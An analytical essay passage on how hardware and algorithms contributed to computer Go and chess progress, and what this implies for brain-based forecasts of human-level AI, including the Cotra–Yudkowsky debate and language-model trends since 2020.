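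### Later programs needed less hardware

DeepMind quickly cut the hardware its Go programs needed during a game, which would be surprising if Go had been waiting mainly for faster machines. AlphaGo Zero, announced in October 2017, played on four TPUs, compared with 48 for the version that beat Lee. The four chips may have been newer and faster, so the saving in computing power could be smaller than the drop in chip count. AlphaGo Zero was also much stronger. *Truth From Zero* (2017) gives its rating as 5,185, over 1,500 points above the best human.

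DeepMind paid for this with much more training. AlphaGo Zero's larger version trained on up to 29 million games against itself, according to *Search-contempt* (2025), and Nvidia's slides give 1,600 simulations per move. With about 150 moves in a game, this comes to

$$29 \times 10^{6} \times 150 \times 1{,}600 \approx 7 \times 10^{12} \text{ simulations}$$

The original AlphaGo had also generated 30 million games to train its value network, but it chose each move with one evaluation of the policy network. AlphaGo Zero's games therefore took about 1,500 times as many network evaluations. Its network was also much deeper, with up to about 80 layers instead of 13.

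Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how training can replace computation during play. He used Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. He trained about 200 networks on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, using the method of AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero. He saved 2,800 versions of these networks at different stages of training and played them against each other. He then took a sample of the versions trained on the largest board and varied how far they searched during play. Each tenfold increase in training compute let a program reach the same strength with about a fifteenth of the play-time compute, until it was searching only a single position.

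At this rate, reducing play-time compute to a twelfth, as in the step from 48 TPUs to four, would take about eight times as much training. AlphaGo Zero's increase in training was far larger, which helps explain why it became stronger while using less compute to play. But Hex on a small board is much simpler than Go, so the rate for Go could be quite different.

Jones also found that strength rose smoothly with training compute, by about 500 Elo points per tenfold increase on every board size. He saw none of the sudden jumps he had wondered about, in which the network would seem to acquire a key insight at some level of compute. Results from the smaller boards predicted how much compute the larger ones would need. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similar results for Connect Four and Pentago. Hardware-driven forecasts can therefore work well once someone has found the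 method, but they are much less useful for predicting when that will happen.

The cost of training fell quickly too, once DeepMind had shown that self-play worked. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, estimated that AlphaZero reached AlphaGo Zero's strength in Go with an eighth of the computation, about a year later. AlphaZero's whole training run used 4.4 times less computation, and it matched AlphaGo Zero after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps:

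$$4.4 \times \frac{700{,}000}{390{,}000} \approx 8$$

Hernandez and Brown warned that this improvement came from one research group over a short period, so it doesn't establish a long-term rate. Training AlphaZero still took a great deal of computation. Its main run for Go used 5,000 TPUs for several days, or about 41 TPU-years. Facebook's reimplementation, ELF OpenGo, used 2,000 GPUs for about two weeks, or 74 GPU-years.

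David Wu's program KataGo reduced the computation needed for training much further. Wu (2019) reports in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* that it passed ELF OpenGo after 19 days on about 27 GPUs, or 1.4 GPU-years. That is about a fiftieth of the GPU time used to train ELF OpenGo on the same type of chip. Like AlphaGo Zero, KataGo started from random play and used no human games.

One of Wu's improvements resolved a conflict between training the network to estimate the chance of winning and training it to choose moves. Each game gives only one result from which to learn the chance of winning, so many games with short searches are best for that. Learning to choose moves takes much longer searches. KataGo used long searches for a quarter of its moves and short searches for the rest, and learned only from the positions with long searches.

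In another improvement, the network also predicted the final score and which player would own each point of the board. The final ownership of the board directly shows which part of the position the program misjudged, information that a loss alone doesn't provide.

To measure each improvement, Wu repeated the first two days of training without it. Leaving one out made training take between 1.25 and 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength, and these factors multiply to about 9. He thought the combined figure was probably too low, because several of the improvements became more useful as training went on. The improvements specific to Go accounted for a factor of about 2.6. Knowledge of Go therefore still helped two years after AlphaGo Zero, which goes against the stronger reading of Sutton's "bitter lesson".

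None of KataGo's improvements required faster chips than DeepMind had in 2017. This supports the algorithmic view, because researchers were still finding large efficiency gains on existing hardware. But Wu measured each improvement with two-day runs on modern GPUs, and each run would have taken months or years on much slower machines.

Programmers kept using more computing power even after they had found ways to train with less. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) puts the training of a later KataGo network at 15,881 GPU-days or more, at least 30 times as much as Wu's first run. Programmers evidently preferred a stronger program to one that needed less computing power, so the best Go program in a given year can use far more than human-level play requires.

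Recent research has continued to look for ways to train with less computation, mostly in smaller experiments. *Search-contempt* proposes a different search for self-play in chess, and gives a rough guess that training a program like AlphaZero cost tens of millions of dollars. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) discusses starting self-play games from chosen positions instead of an empty board, a method that had already made learning more efficient in 9 by 9 Go. In September 2026, *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* still treated KataGo as the closest practical model for training with limited computing power, but noted that methods that reduce computation in Go may not do so in chess.

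All these savings use a program that already worked as the baseline. Hernandez and Brown pointed out that the largest gains may come earlier, when a new method first makes an achievement possible. They guessed that DQN, DeepMind's earlier program for Atari video games, could easily have needed a thousand times as much computation as AlphaGo to reach the same strength in Go.

### The first year a program like AlphaGo was affordable

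We can compare the explanations more directly by asking when researchers could first have afforded to use AlphaGo's method, had they known it decades earlier. A date around 2016 would mean that the obstacle was hardware, while a much earlier one would mean that researchers lacked the idea, or someone willing to pay for it.

AlphaGo's training compute follows from the design in the paper by Silver and colleagues. Most of the arithmetic in the policy network takes place in 11 layers, each of which applies 192 filters of 3 by 3 points to 192 sets of values across the 361 points of the board:

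$$11 \times 361 \times 9 \times 192^{2} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{9} \text{ multiplications}$$

With the first layer and the additions, evaluating one position takes about 2.8 billion floating-point operations. Training on a position takes about three times as many, because the program must also work out how to adjust the weights. The value network has a similar design.

| Stage | Positions | Operations |
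|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict human moves | 5.4 billion | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| Improving the policy network by self-play | 0.2 billion | 0.1 × 10¹⁹ |
| Generating games for the value network | 4.5 billion | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| Training the value network | 1.6 billion | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| Total | | 7.3 × 10¹⁹ |

This total is for the version that beat Fan Hui. Hernandez and Brown didn't have enough information to estimate the training compute of the version that beat Lee. That version trained for several months instead of one, so it is reasonable to assume it used six times as much compute, or 4.4 × 10²⁰ operations.

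The computation needed to train KataGo depends on the strength required. Wu measured it in evaluations of KataGo's final network, each of which takes about 17 billion operations. The two-day runs used the equivalent of 2.5 billion evaluations, or 4.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, and reached roughly the strength of a human professional. For the full run, the number of searches gives an upper limit of 6.6 × 10²¹ operations. The true figure is probably about a third of this, or 2 × 10²¹, because the program used smaller networks at first and reused parts of earlier searches.

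By this count, KataGo's two-day run took a little over half as much computation as AlphaGo's training for the Fan Hui match, and the full run took almost 30 times as much. KataGo's fiftyfold reduction in computation is relative to ELF OpenGo, which had used far more training than the original AlphaGo. KataGo's method has its clearest advantage over the 2016 method during play. To run 1,600 simulations per move at one minute a move, KataGo's final network needs about as much computing power as DeepMind got from a single GPU in 2015.

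Suppose a well-funded group can pay for 5,000 chips, the number DeepMind used in AlphaZero's main run, and can train for six months. DeepMind's 50 training GPUs each averaged about 0.5 trillion operations per second in 2015. At that rate, 5,000 of them would perform about 4 × 10²² operations in six months. This is 91 times the number assumed for AlphaGo's training for the Lee match, so the group could have done that training with chips 91 times slower.

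The final assumption is how fast chips improved. Hernandez and Brown give the original rate of Moore's law as an elevenfold improvement over seven years, which is a doubling every 24 months. Moravec's rate for the 1980s was a doubling every 18 months. The table counts back from the beginning of 2016 at both rates, for chips of the same price.

| Requirement | How much slower the chips could be | First year, 24-month doubling | First year, 18-month doubling |
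|---|---|---|---|
| Training AlphaGo for the Lee match | 91 times | 2003 | 2006 |
| Running AlphaGo on the equivalent of 280 GPUs | 18 times | 2007 | 2009 |
| KataGo's two-day run | 930 times | 1996 | 2001 |
| KataGo's full run | 20 times | 2007 | 2009 |

With the 2016 method, the group has to meet the requirements in both of the first two rows, so the earliest date is between 2007 and 2009. The bottleneck is running the program during a match, but the group could train for longer to reduce the search needed. At Jones's exchange rate between training and search, about twice as much training would balance the two requirements and move the date to between 2005 and 2007.

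Using thousands of slow chips during a game would be difficult, though. AlphaGo gained almost nothing from its first step beyond a single machine, and Deep Blue ran at only about a fifth of its theoretical speed. If a cluster of 5,000 chips lost four-fifths of its power, the date for running AlphaGo would move from 2007–2009 to 2012–2013. The overall range for the 2016 method is then roughly 2005 to 2013.

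For KataGo's method, the table gives a range from 1996 to 2009. A two-day run probably falls short of Lee's level, since Brundage put Lee about 600 rating points above the professional Fan Hui, but the full run well exceeds it. If reaching Lee's level took 3 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly midway between the two runs on a logarithmic scale, the date would be between 2001 and 2005.

These dates are probably too early, because they are based only on the final training run. DeepMind and Wu also had to try designs that failed. If this experimentation took ten times as much computation as the final run, training AlphaGo would first have been affordable between 2009 and 2011. If it took a hundred times as much, the date would be 2016, the year AlphaGo won. The calculation also assumes that processors of the early 2000s suited neural networks as well as GPUs did, which is unlikely. AlphaGo's method also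 required a large archive of strong human games, although KataGo's did not.

Brundage's claim is therefore well supported for 1996, since only the most optimistic estimate makes KataGo's method affordable by then. The claim is less certain for 2006, because although AlphaGo's algorithms would probably have been too expensive for even a very rich group, KataGo's might have been affordable.

A hardware overhang of several years before 2016 is plausible, but using it would have taken an unusual sponsor. With a budget of 280 chips instead of 5,000, 2016 is the first year anyone could have run AlphaGo's largest version. A sponsor in 2008 would have had to pay for thousands of chips before anyone had built a strong Go network. The first clear evidence that deep networks could play well came in the papers of December 2014 and February 2015. By then DeepMind had a rich owner in Google, which bought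 it in 2014, reportedly for over $500 million, according to a University of Alberta timeline. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui in October 2015, ten months after the first of those papers.

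## What the two games show about brain-scale hardware and human-level AI

Moravec used Deep Blue's win to support his estimate of 100 million MIPS for the human brain. The win was consistent with that estimate if Kasparov could apply 1/30 of his brainpower to chess. The same comparison gives very different results for better chess programs and the Go machines.

### Moravec's 1/30 after Stockfish and AlphaGo

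According to *Measuring hardware overhang*, Stockfish 8 needs only 68 MIPS to play at Kasparov's level. By Moravec's reasoning, Kasparov's efficiency at chess would then be

$$\frac{68}{10^{8}} \approx \frac{1}{1{,}500{,}000}$$

The estimated efficiency of Kasparov's brain at chess falls from 1/30 by a factor of about 44,000 when Stockfish replaces Deep Blue in the comparison. Chess programs had improved, even though his brain hadn't changed. The original 1/30 therefore depended on how Deep Blue searched as well as on how Kasparov thought.

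Even 68 MIPS may be too high. At three minutes a move, Stockfish needs to search about 460 positions per second. At Moravec's average of 16,000 instructions per position, that is about 7 MIPS, which lowers the efficiency to roughly 1 in 14 million.

Deep Blue had less computing power than Moravec's estimate for the human brain. If AlphaGo used 7,500 times as much as Deep Blue, it ran at 22.5 billion MIPS, or 225 times that estimate. In that case, either the estimate is too low or AlphaGo used far more computation than playing at Lee's level requires.

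The number also depends on how operations are counted. DeepMind's GPUs averaged about 0.5 trillion operations per second in training. At that rate, the 280 GPUs of AlphaGo's largest test machine would have performed 140 trillion per second. This is 1.4 times Moravec's figure if one floating-point operation counts as one instruction. The last three rows of the table use this conversion and ignore the CPUs.

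| Program and machine | Speed in MIPS | Relative to Moravec's brain estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | 3 million | 1/30 |
| Stockfish 8 at Kasparov's level | 68 | 1/1,500,000 |
| AlphaGo at 7,500 times Deep Blue | 22.5 billion | 225 times |
| AlphaGo on 280 GPUs | 140 million | 1.4 times |
| AlphaGo on 8 GPUs | 4 million | 1/25 |
| KataGo, 1,600 simulations a minute | 450,000 | 1/220 |

Someone who wanted to confirm the brain estimate could choose the 280-GPU machine and conclude that matching a Go champion takes about as much computing power as one brain. The eight-GPU machine, which was about as strong as Fan Hui, gives a figure close to the 1/30 of a brain needed to match Kasparov at chess.

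The reason so many results seem to fit is that the comparison has too many unknowns. Suppose a machine draws level with a person at speed M. Then

$$M = B \times e \times w$$

where B is the brain's computing power, e is the share of it that the person applies usefully to the game, and w is how many times more computation the program uses than that share. A match gives a value only for M. Moravec had already estimated B, and in effect he set w to 1 and solved for e. With a brain estimate a thousand times higher, he would have found an efficiency a thousand times lower, and nobody could have shown that Kasparov's real efficiency was different. If e comes out above 1, as it does for AlphaGo, the forecaster can raise w instead.

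This freedom makes the yardstick nearly useless for predicting when the next achievement will come. The highest and lowest figures in the table differ by a factor of about 330 million, or 28 doublings. At 18 months per doubling, that is 42 years. A forecaster in 1997 who assumed that Go players were also 1/30 efficient would have concluded that a machine as fast as Deep Blue was already fast enough for Go.

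### Skills the brain evolved for

Moravec could answer part of this criticism, because he never expected people to be equally efficient at everything. He pictured human abilities as a landscape that improving computers slowly flood. Arithmetic and rote memorization lie in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the high peaks. Survival long depended on these last skills, so the brain should perform them efficiently. The yardstick applies best to them, and machines should overtake people at chess well before they have the computing power of a whole brain.

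He estimated that people do general-purpose calculation at less than a millionth of a MIPS, an efficiency below 1 in 100 trillion. If people are that inefficient at arithmetic and close to fully efficient at seeing, an efficiency of 1 in 1.5 million at chess is possible.

This answer defends the brain estimate against the evidence from Stockfish, but it also removes the support that Moravec drew from Deep Blue. His view was compatible with any result for chess between those for arithmetic and vision, so Deep Blue's figure of 1/30 is very weak evidence about the brain's computing power.

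AlphaGo needs a different answer, which is that Moravec's estimate was for "very efficient programs" that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons accomplish together. The first program to reach a given level is rarely very efficient. On this reading, 100 million MIPS is an upper bound on the computing power needed once good programs exist, and both games are consistent with that bound. KataGo, for instance, needs about 1/220 of that computing power.

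There are good reasons to expect programs to improve on the brain's methods. In the commentary that includes Hanson's objections, Moravec pointed out that the brain's very slow components limit how it can organise a computation, while robots with fast serial processors have more options. Yudkowsky similarly argues that a fast processor can imitate a thousand parallel steps by doing them one after another, but a thousand slow processors can't always do a thousand serial steps at once, because some steps depend on the result of the previous one.

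But this kind of upper bound can't be used to predict a date, since nobody knows when the good programs will exist. By the 7,500-fold comparison, AlphaGo exceeded the bound by a factor of 225 when it beat Lee. The two games also don't test the bound for the skills where it matters most. Moravec expected robots to see and move around as well as lizards by 2010, and a chess or Go program needs neither ability.

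### What makes board games unusual

Chess and Go are a poor sample of the problems that AI researchers have worked on, because both are famous and machines won at both. Moravec called computer chess "a thin slice of AI", and its prestige had brought it unusual resources. Checkers attracted much less attention, and few people noticed that a program called Chinook had consistently beaten the human champion since 1994. Prestige makes a win come sooner, so the dates of the chess and Go wins are probably too early to guide forecasts for equally difficult problems without a sponsor.

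Looking only at famous wins also leaves out projects that failed despite having powerful machines. In the 1950s, AI researchers used the largest computers of the day, but a big American project to translate Russian scientific papers into English had disappointing results. In the 1998 commentary, Duch gave the later example of the Fifth Generation project, which had emphasised how many logical inferences per second its computers would perform. He wrote that "not much came out of it".

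Moravec attributed the early failures to machines that were still much too slow. That could be right, since programs were translating languages by 1998 on far faster computers. But he could also explain a failure by too little computing power and a success by enough of it, so such cases can't test his theory without a threshold stated in advance.

Chess and Go have exact rules, so a program can calculate the position after any sequence of moves without error. Extra speed lets it look further ahead and usually play better. Programs lack this advantage in most other work. A robot deciding how to cross a crowded room has to predict what people and objects will do, and searching further ahead may not help if its predictions are bad. Board games therefore tend to make faster hardware look more useful than it would be elsewhere without better models of the world.

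Self-play biases the lesson in the same direction because it turns computing power into training examples. Speech researchers had to collect their examples from people. Moravec describes Sphinx II, a 1992 speech recognition program that learned from hundreds of hours of recordings supplied by thousands of volunteers at Carnegie Mellon. A faster computer would have processed those recordings sooner, but it wouldn't have produced more of them.

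A clear score helps software more than hardware, because programmers can use it to test every change. It is much harder to tell whether a change has made a system more generally intelligent, and *Measuring hardware overhang* notes that most problems are harder to measure than chess. This suggests that algorithms for general intelligence should improve more slowly than chess programs did, although language models are some evidence against this so far.

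Games can also make hardware look less important than it is. A chess program may take three minutes to choose a move, and an old computer can use all of that time, but a self-driving car has to react immediately. Hippke remarks that you can't run a self-driving car on an Atari, however good the algorithm is. Some abilities therefore require a minimum hardware speed that better programming can't remove, and we can't infer that minimum from an experiment that finds Kasparov-level chess at 68 MIPS.

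There is no known way to add these biases together, so a finding that hardware supplied half of the progress in chess is weak evidence that it will supply half of the progress towards human-level AI.

### The 2021 dispute over brain-based forecasts

Forecasters have nevertheless continued to base their forecasts on the brain. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, published a report on when "transformative AI" would arrive. It shifted the focus from the computing power needed to run a brain-sized program to the computing power needed to train one. *Biological Anchors*, an essay about the report and the dispute that followed, gives Cotra's estimates as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

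Cotra based these estimates on several biological quantities, or anchors. Some started from the computing power of the brain and the length of the tasks a system would have to learn. The largest was all the computation animal brains performed during evolution, about 10⁴⁵ operations. She weighted the anchors and projected growth in spending, falls in hardware prices and improvements in algorithms to estimate when researchers could afford the training.

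Yudkowsky thought this repeated Moravec's mistake with a different biological quantity. He wrote his reply as an imaginary debate with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others. Its main argument is that the date depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much researchers know, and how much computing power AI requires at each level of knowledge. In symbols, human-level AI arrives at the time t when

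$$H(t) = R(K(t))$$

The available hardware grows over time, and the hardware required for human-level AI falls as researchers learn more, so the two eventually meet. Forecasters have good graphs only of the available hardware. Yudkowsky argued that the brain doesn't tell us how much hardware human engineers would need, because it gives the figure for one design, which evolution found by very different methods.

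He compared this with energy. The brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts, because we know how differently brains and chips use energy. He thought Moravec's comparison would seem just as silly if we knew equally well how each uses computation.

The analogy with energy is persuasive against treating the brain figure as a precise requirement, but it doesn't show that the figure is irrelevant, because computation is more closely related to the task than energy is. For example, a vision program and the retina both have to find edges in an image, so Moravec could compare the work involved. The table of chess and Go machines supports the more limited criticism that the brain figure gives very little help in predicting when human-level AI will arrive, because different programs can do the same job with very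 different amounts of computation.

#### A back-test on Go

Yudkowsky also applied Cotra's model to Go. The model assumed that better algorithms halved the computation needed for a task every two to three years. He calculated that, if so, someone using only the technology of 2006 should have been able to reach professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's computing power, a result he presented as implausible.

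DeepMind's ratings give his objection some support. By the average gain that Thompson and colleagues found, Crazy Stone on 1,920 CPUs would have a rating of about 2,370. Sixteen times as much computing power would add

$$246 \times \log_{10} 16 \approx 296 \text{ points}$$

and bring it to about 2,670. Fan Hui was at 2,908 and Lee at around 3,500. Reaching Fan Hui's level would take roughly 150 times the computing power of the 1,920-CPU machine, and reaching Lee's about 40,000 times. These multiples ignore AlphaGo's GPUs, and they would be smaller if measured against its whole cluster. But Crazy Stone also included many improvements made after 2006, so they still probably understate how much computing power the older methods would have needed. It's also quite possible that no amount would have been enough in practice.

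Cotra replied in the comments that her model didn't hold the technology fixed in this way. She imagined a fairly large team of good researchers, about the size of AlphaGo's, with two to five years and as much computing power as its budget could buy. The requirement for a given year was the cost of the best plan such a team could come up with. She thought a team could have reached AlphaGo's level several years earlier with significantly more computing power, but didn't know how much more.

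This definition answers Yudkowsky's example, because a team that started in 2006 could have invented something by 2011. It is also hard to check, because nobody gave a Go team an almost unlimited budget in 2006, and we can't tell whether such a team would have turned to deep networks. If it had, the method would have become affordable for a very rich sponsor sometime between 2005 and 2013. The answer depends on whether a large budget helps researchers find the right idea, and Hanson found the same uncertainty in Moravec's model.

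#### An upper bound, and a better alternative

Yudkowsky had his imaginary opponents ask whether the calculation at least gave a soft upper bound. He answered that the calculation assumed the method would work at all. He suspected that a GPT-style language model trained at the calculated size would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. His opponents then pointed out that if the method might fail at any size, he couldn't also claim that Cotra's estimate was predictably too high.

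He accepted this and separated his two claims. He thought the biological calculation provided almost no evidence about the date, and he had independently concluded that 2050 was too late a date for AI. The second claim has more to do with how fast he expected researchers to find new methods than with any fault in the brain estimate.

Christiano objected that Yudkowsky hadn't shown that any other method worked better. He argued that you can't say a forecasting method has failed historically without comparing its record with the alternatives, and forecasts of this kind looked relatively good to him. Yudkowsky's own record didn't help his case, since his essay recalls that in 1999 he had named 2020 as the most realistic date for a self-improving AI to transcend human intelligence.

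The chess and Go records offer some support for Christiano. Hsu's hardware forecast for Go, for instance, was more accurate than Coulom's judgement. In chess, however, Kurzweil did better by extending a trend in playing strength. None of the well-known forecasts for either game started from the brain's computing power, and Moravec applied his yardstick to chess only after Deep Blue had won. The games therefore allow a comparison of hardware trends with other methods, but they don't include a successful forecast based on the brain's computing power.

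### What Moravec actually predicted

Part of the argument was whether Moravec's forecast had already failed. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Moravec predicts in *Mind Children* (1988) that human-level AI will arrive in about 2010, when supercomputers reach 10 trillion operations per second. Yudkowsky notes that supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, so the hardware forecast was very good but the AI forecast was wrong.

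Christiano called this reading uncharitable. He quoted a passage in which Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach 10 trillion operations per second before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to do so by 2030. Christiano thought the surrounding text suggested that AI would have large effects between those dates. Another commenter cited a passage on "human equivalence in 40 years", which gives 2028. Gwern added that the 1998 paper had treated hardware as a prerequisite and allowed time for further research once it was available.

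Yudkowsky replied that Moravec might have revised his forecast between 1988 and 1998 as the earlier date became less plausible. But the 1988 quotation already includes both machines and both dates. It also fits Moravec's later account of his mid-1980s forecast, which was for a $10,000 computer between 2020 and 2030. The evidence favours Christiano's reading, although the 2010 date is understandable for anyone who thinks the first suitable machine matters most.

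Moravec's statements from 1998 don't give a single date either. In his paper, he predicted that brain-scale hardware would reach home computers before 2030. In his replies to commenters, he wrote of working patiently "towards AI around 2020". He also compared growing machine ability to a flood that would cover the highest peaks of human ability within another half century, or by about 2048. Critics and supporters can therefore each choose the date that suits their case. Only the 2020 date has clearly passed without human-level AI.

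### Language models since 2020

The growth of language models has provided a more recent check on Cotra's assumptions. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, compares those assumptions with figures from Epoch, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. John Crox collected the figures in 2025 to evaluate Tom Davidson's later version of the model. The table shows how much each quantity grows in a year. The first entry for Cotra is her total divided by her assumption for algorithms.

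| Yearly multiple | Cotra's assumption | Epoch's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for the largest training runs | About 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Efficiency of the algorithms | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Both together | 3.6 | 10.7 |

The combined number is growth in effective compute, which counts a better algorithm as if it were extra hardware. In 2020 the model had roughly twelve powers of ten to cross. At constant rates this takes

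$$\frac{12}{\log_{10} 3.6} \approx 22 \text{ years} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{12}{\log_{10} 10.7} \approx 12 \text{ years}$$

In this simple division, correcting only the growth in computing power reduces the wait from 22 years to 18, and correcting only the assumption about algorithms reduces it to 13, so the error about algorithms mattered more. The division doesn't reproduce Cotra's median of 2052.

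Cotra had said that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown, who found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, halved about every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two to three years because researchers had worked directly on image recognition, a narrow problem with a simple score. No one could test directly for transformative AI, she reasoned, so progress towards it would probably be slower.

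That lesson misled her in this case, though it is also the obvious one to draw from games. According to the retrospective, researchers had already found most of the easy improvements for AlexNet's level of performance, while the most advanced systems still had much room to improve. Erdil and Besiroglu found the same effect in image recognition, and Christiano found it in chess.

The meaning of a single figure such as 3.0 a year therefore depends on its target. The figure also combines improvements that would have helped on the computers of 2020 with those that work only in very large training runs. Christiano proposed two chess matches to distinguish between them. If much of the gain depends on scale, slower growth in hardware would slow the apparent progress in algorithms too.

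*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that Davidson's model, using Epoch's figures, predicts human-level AI in 2030. The essay treats this as encouraging because it agrees with current opinion. But human-level AI hasn't arrived, so this only compares one forecast with another, and the forecasters who hold that opinion have seen the same recent progress. The evidence does support Cotra's assumption that progress would continue fairly smoothly as training compute grew. The essay finds that the relation between scale and performance has mostly held, and that the new kind of method Yudkowsky expected has not appeared.

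Training also provides another test of Moravec's figure for the brain. GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations to train. A brain performing 10¹⁴ operations per second would take

$$\frac{10^{23}}{10^{14}} = 10^{9} \text{ seconds} \approx 32 \text{ years}$$

to do as many. By this measure, GPT-3 had already received about as much computation as an adult's brain performs from birth. If the largest runs then grew at Epoch's rate for six years, they would use around 2,000 times as much by 2026. AlphaGo's training for the match with Lee, at about 4.4 × 10²⁰ operations, comes to only 51 days. A Go champion took much less computation to train than a human lifetime, while human-level AI has taken much more and still isn't finished.

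Moravec saw that training might need more computing power than his figure, which he didn't intend as an estimate of training. He expected factory supercomputers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own computer, to process large sets of examples and the factories to copy the results into many robots. Yudkowsky writes that nobody in 1988 could have known how important such a separate training phase would become. By 1998, Moravec had described something quite close to it, but his forecast date didn't account for the computing power it would need.

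So far, language models since 2020 look more like chess than Go. Epoch attributes about 54% of the growth in effective compute to larger training runs and 46% to algorithms, measured in doublings. Grace estimated that about half of the progress in chess also came from hardware. As with Deep Blue, much of the increase in computing power came from spending more, in this case on giant data centres.

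The earlier history has more in common with Go. Training runs began to grow much faster around 2010, as researchers moved to deep learning, and a forecast that extended the older trend would have missed the change. The retrospective identifies another break around 2024, when models began to use more computation while answering. This improved their ability to complete long tasks, much as a Go program plays better when it searches longer, but the essay describes this change as too small to invalidate a forecast measured in powers of ten.
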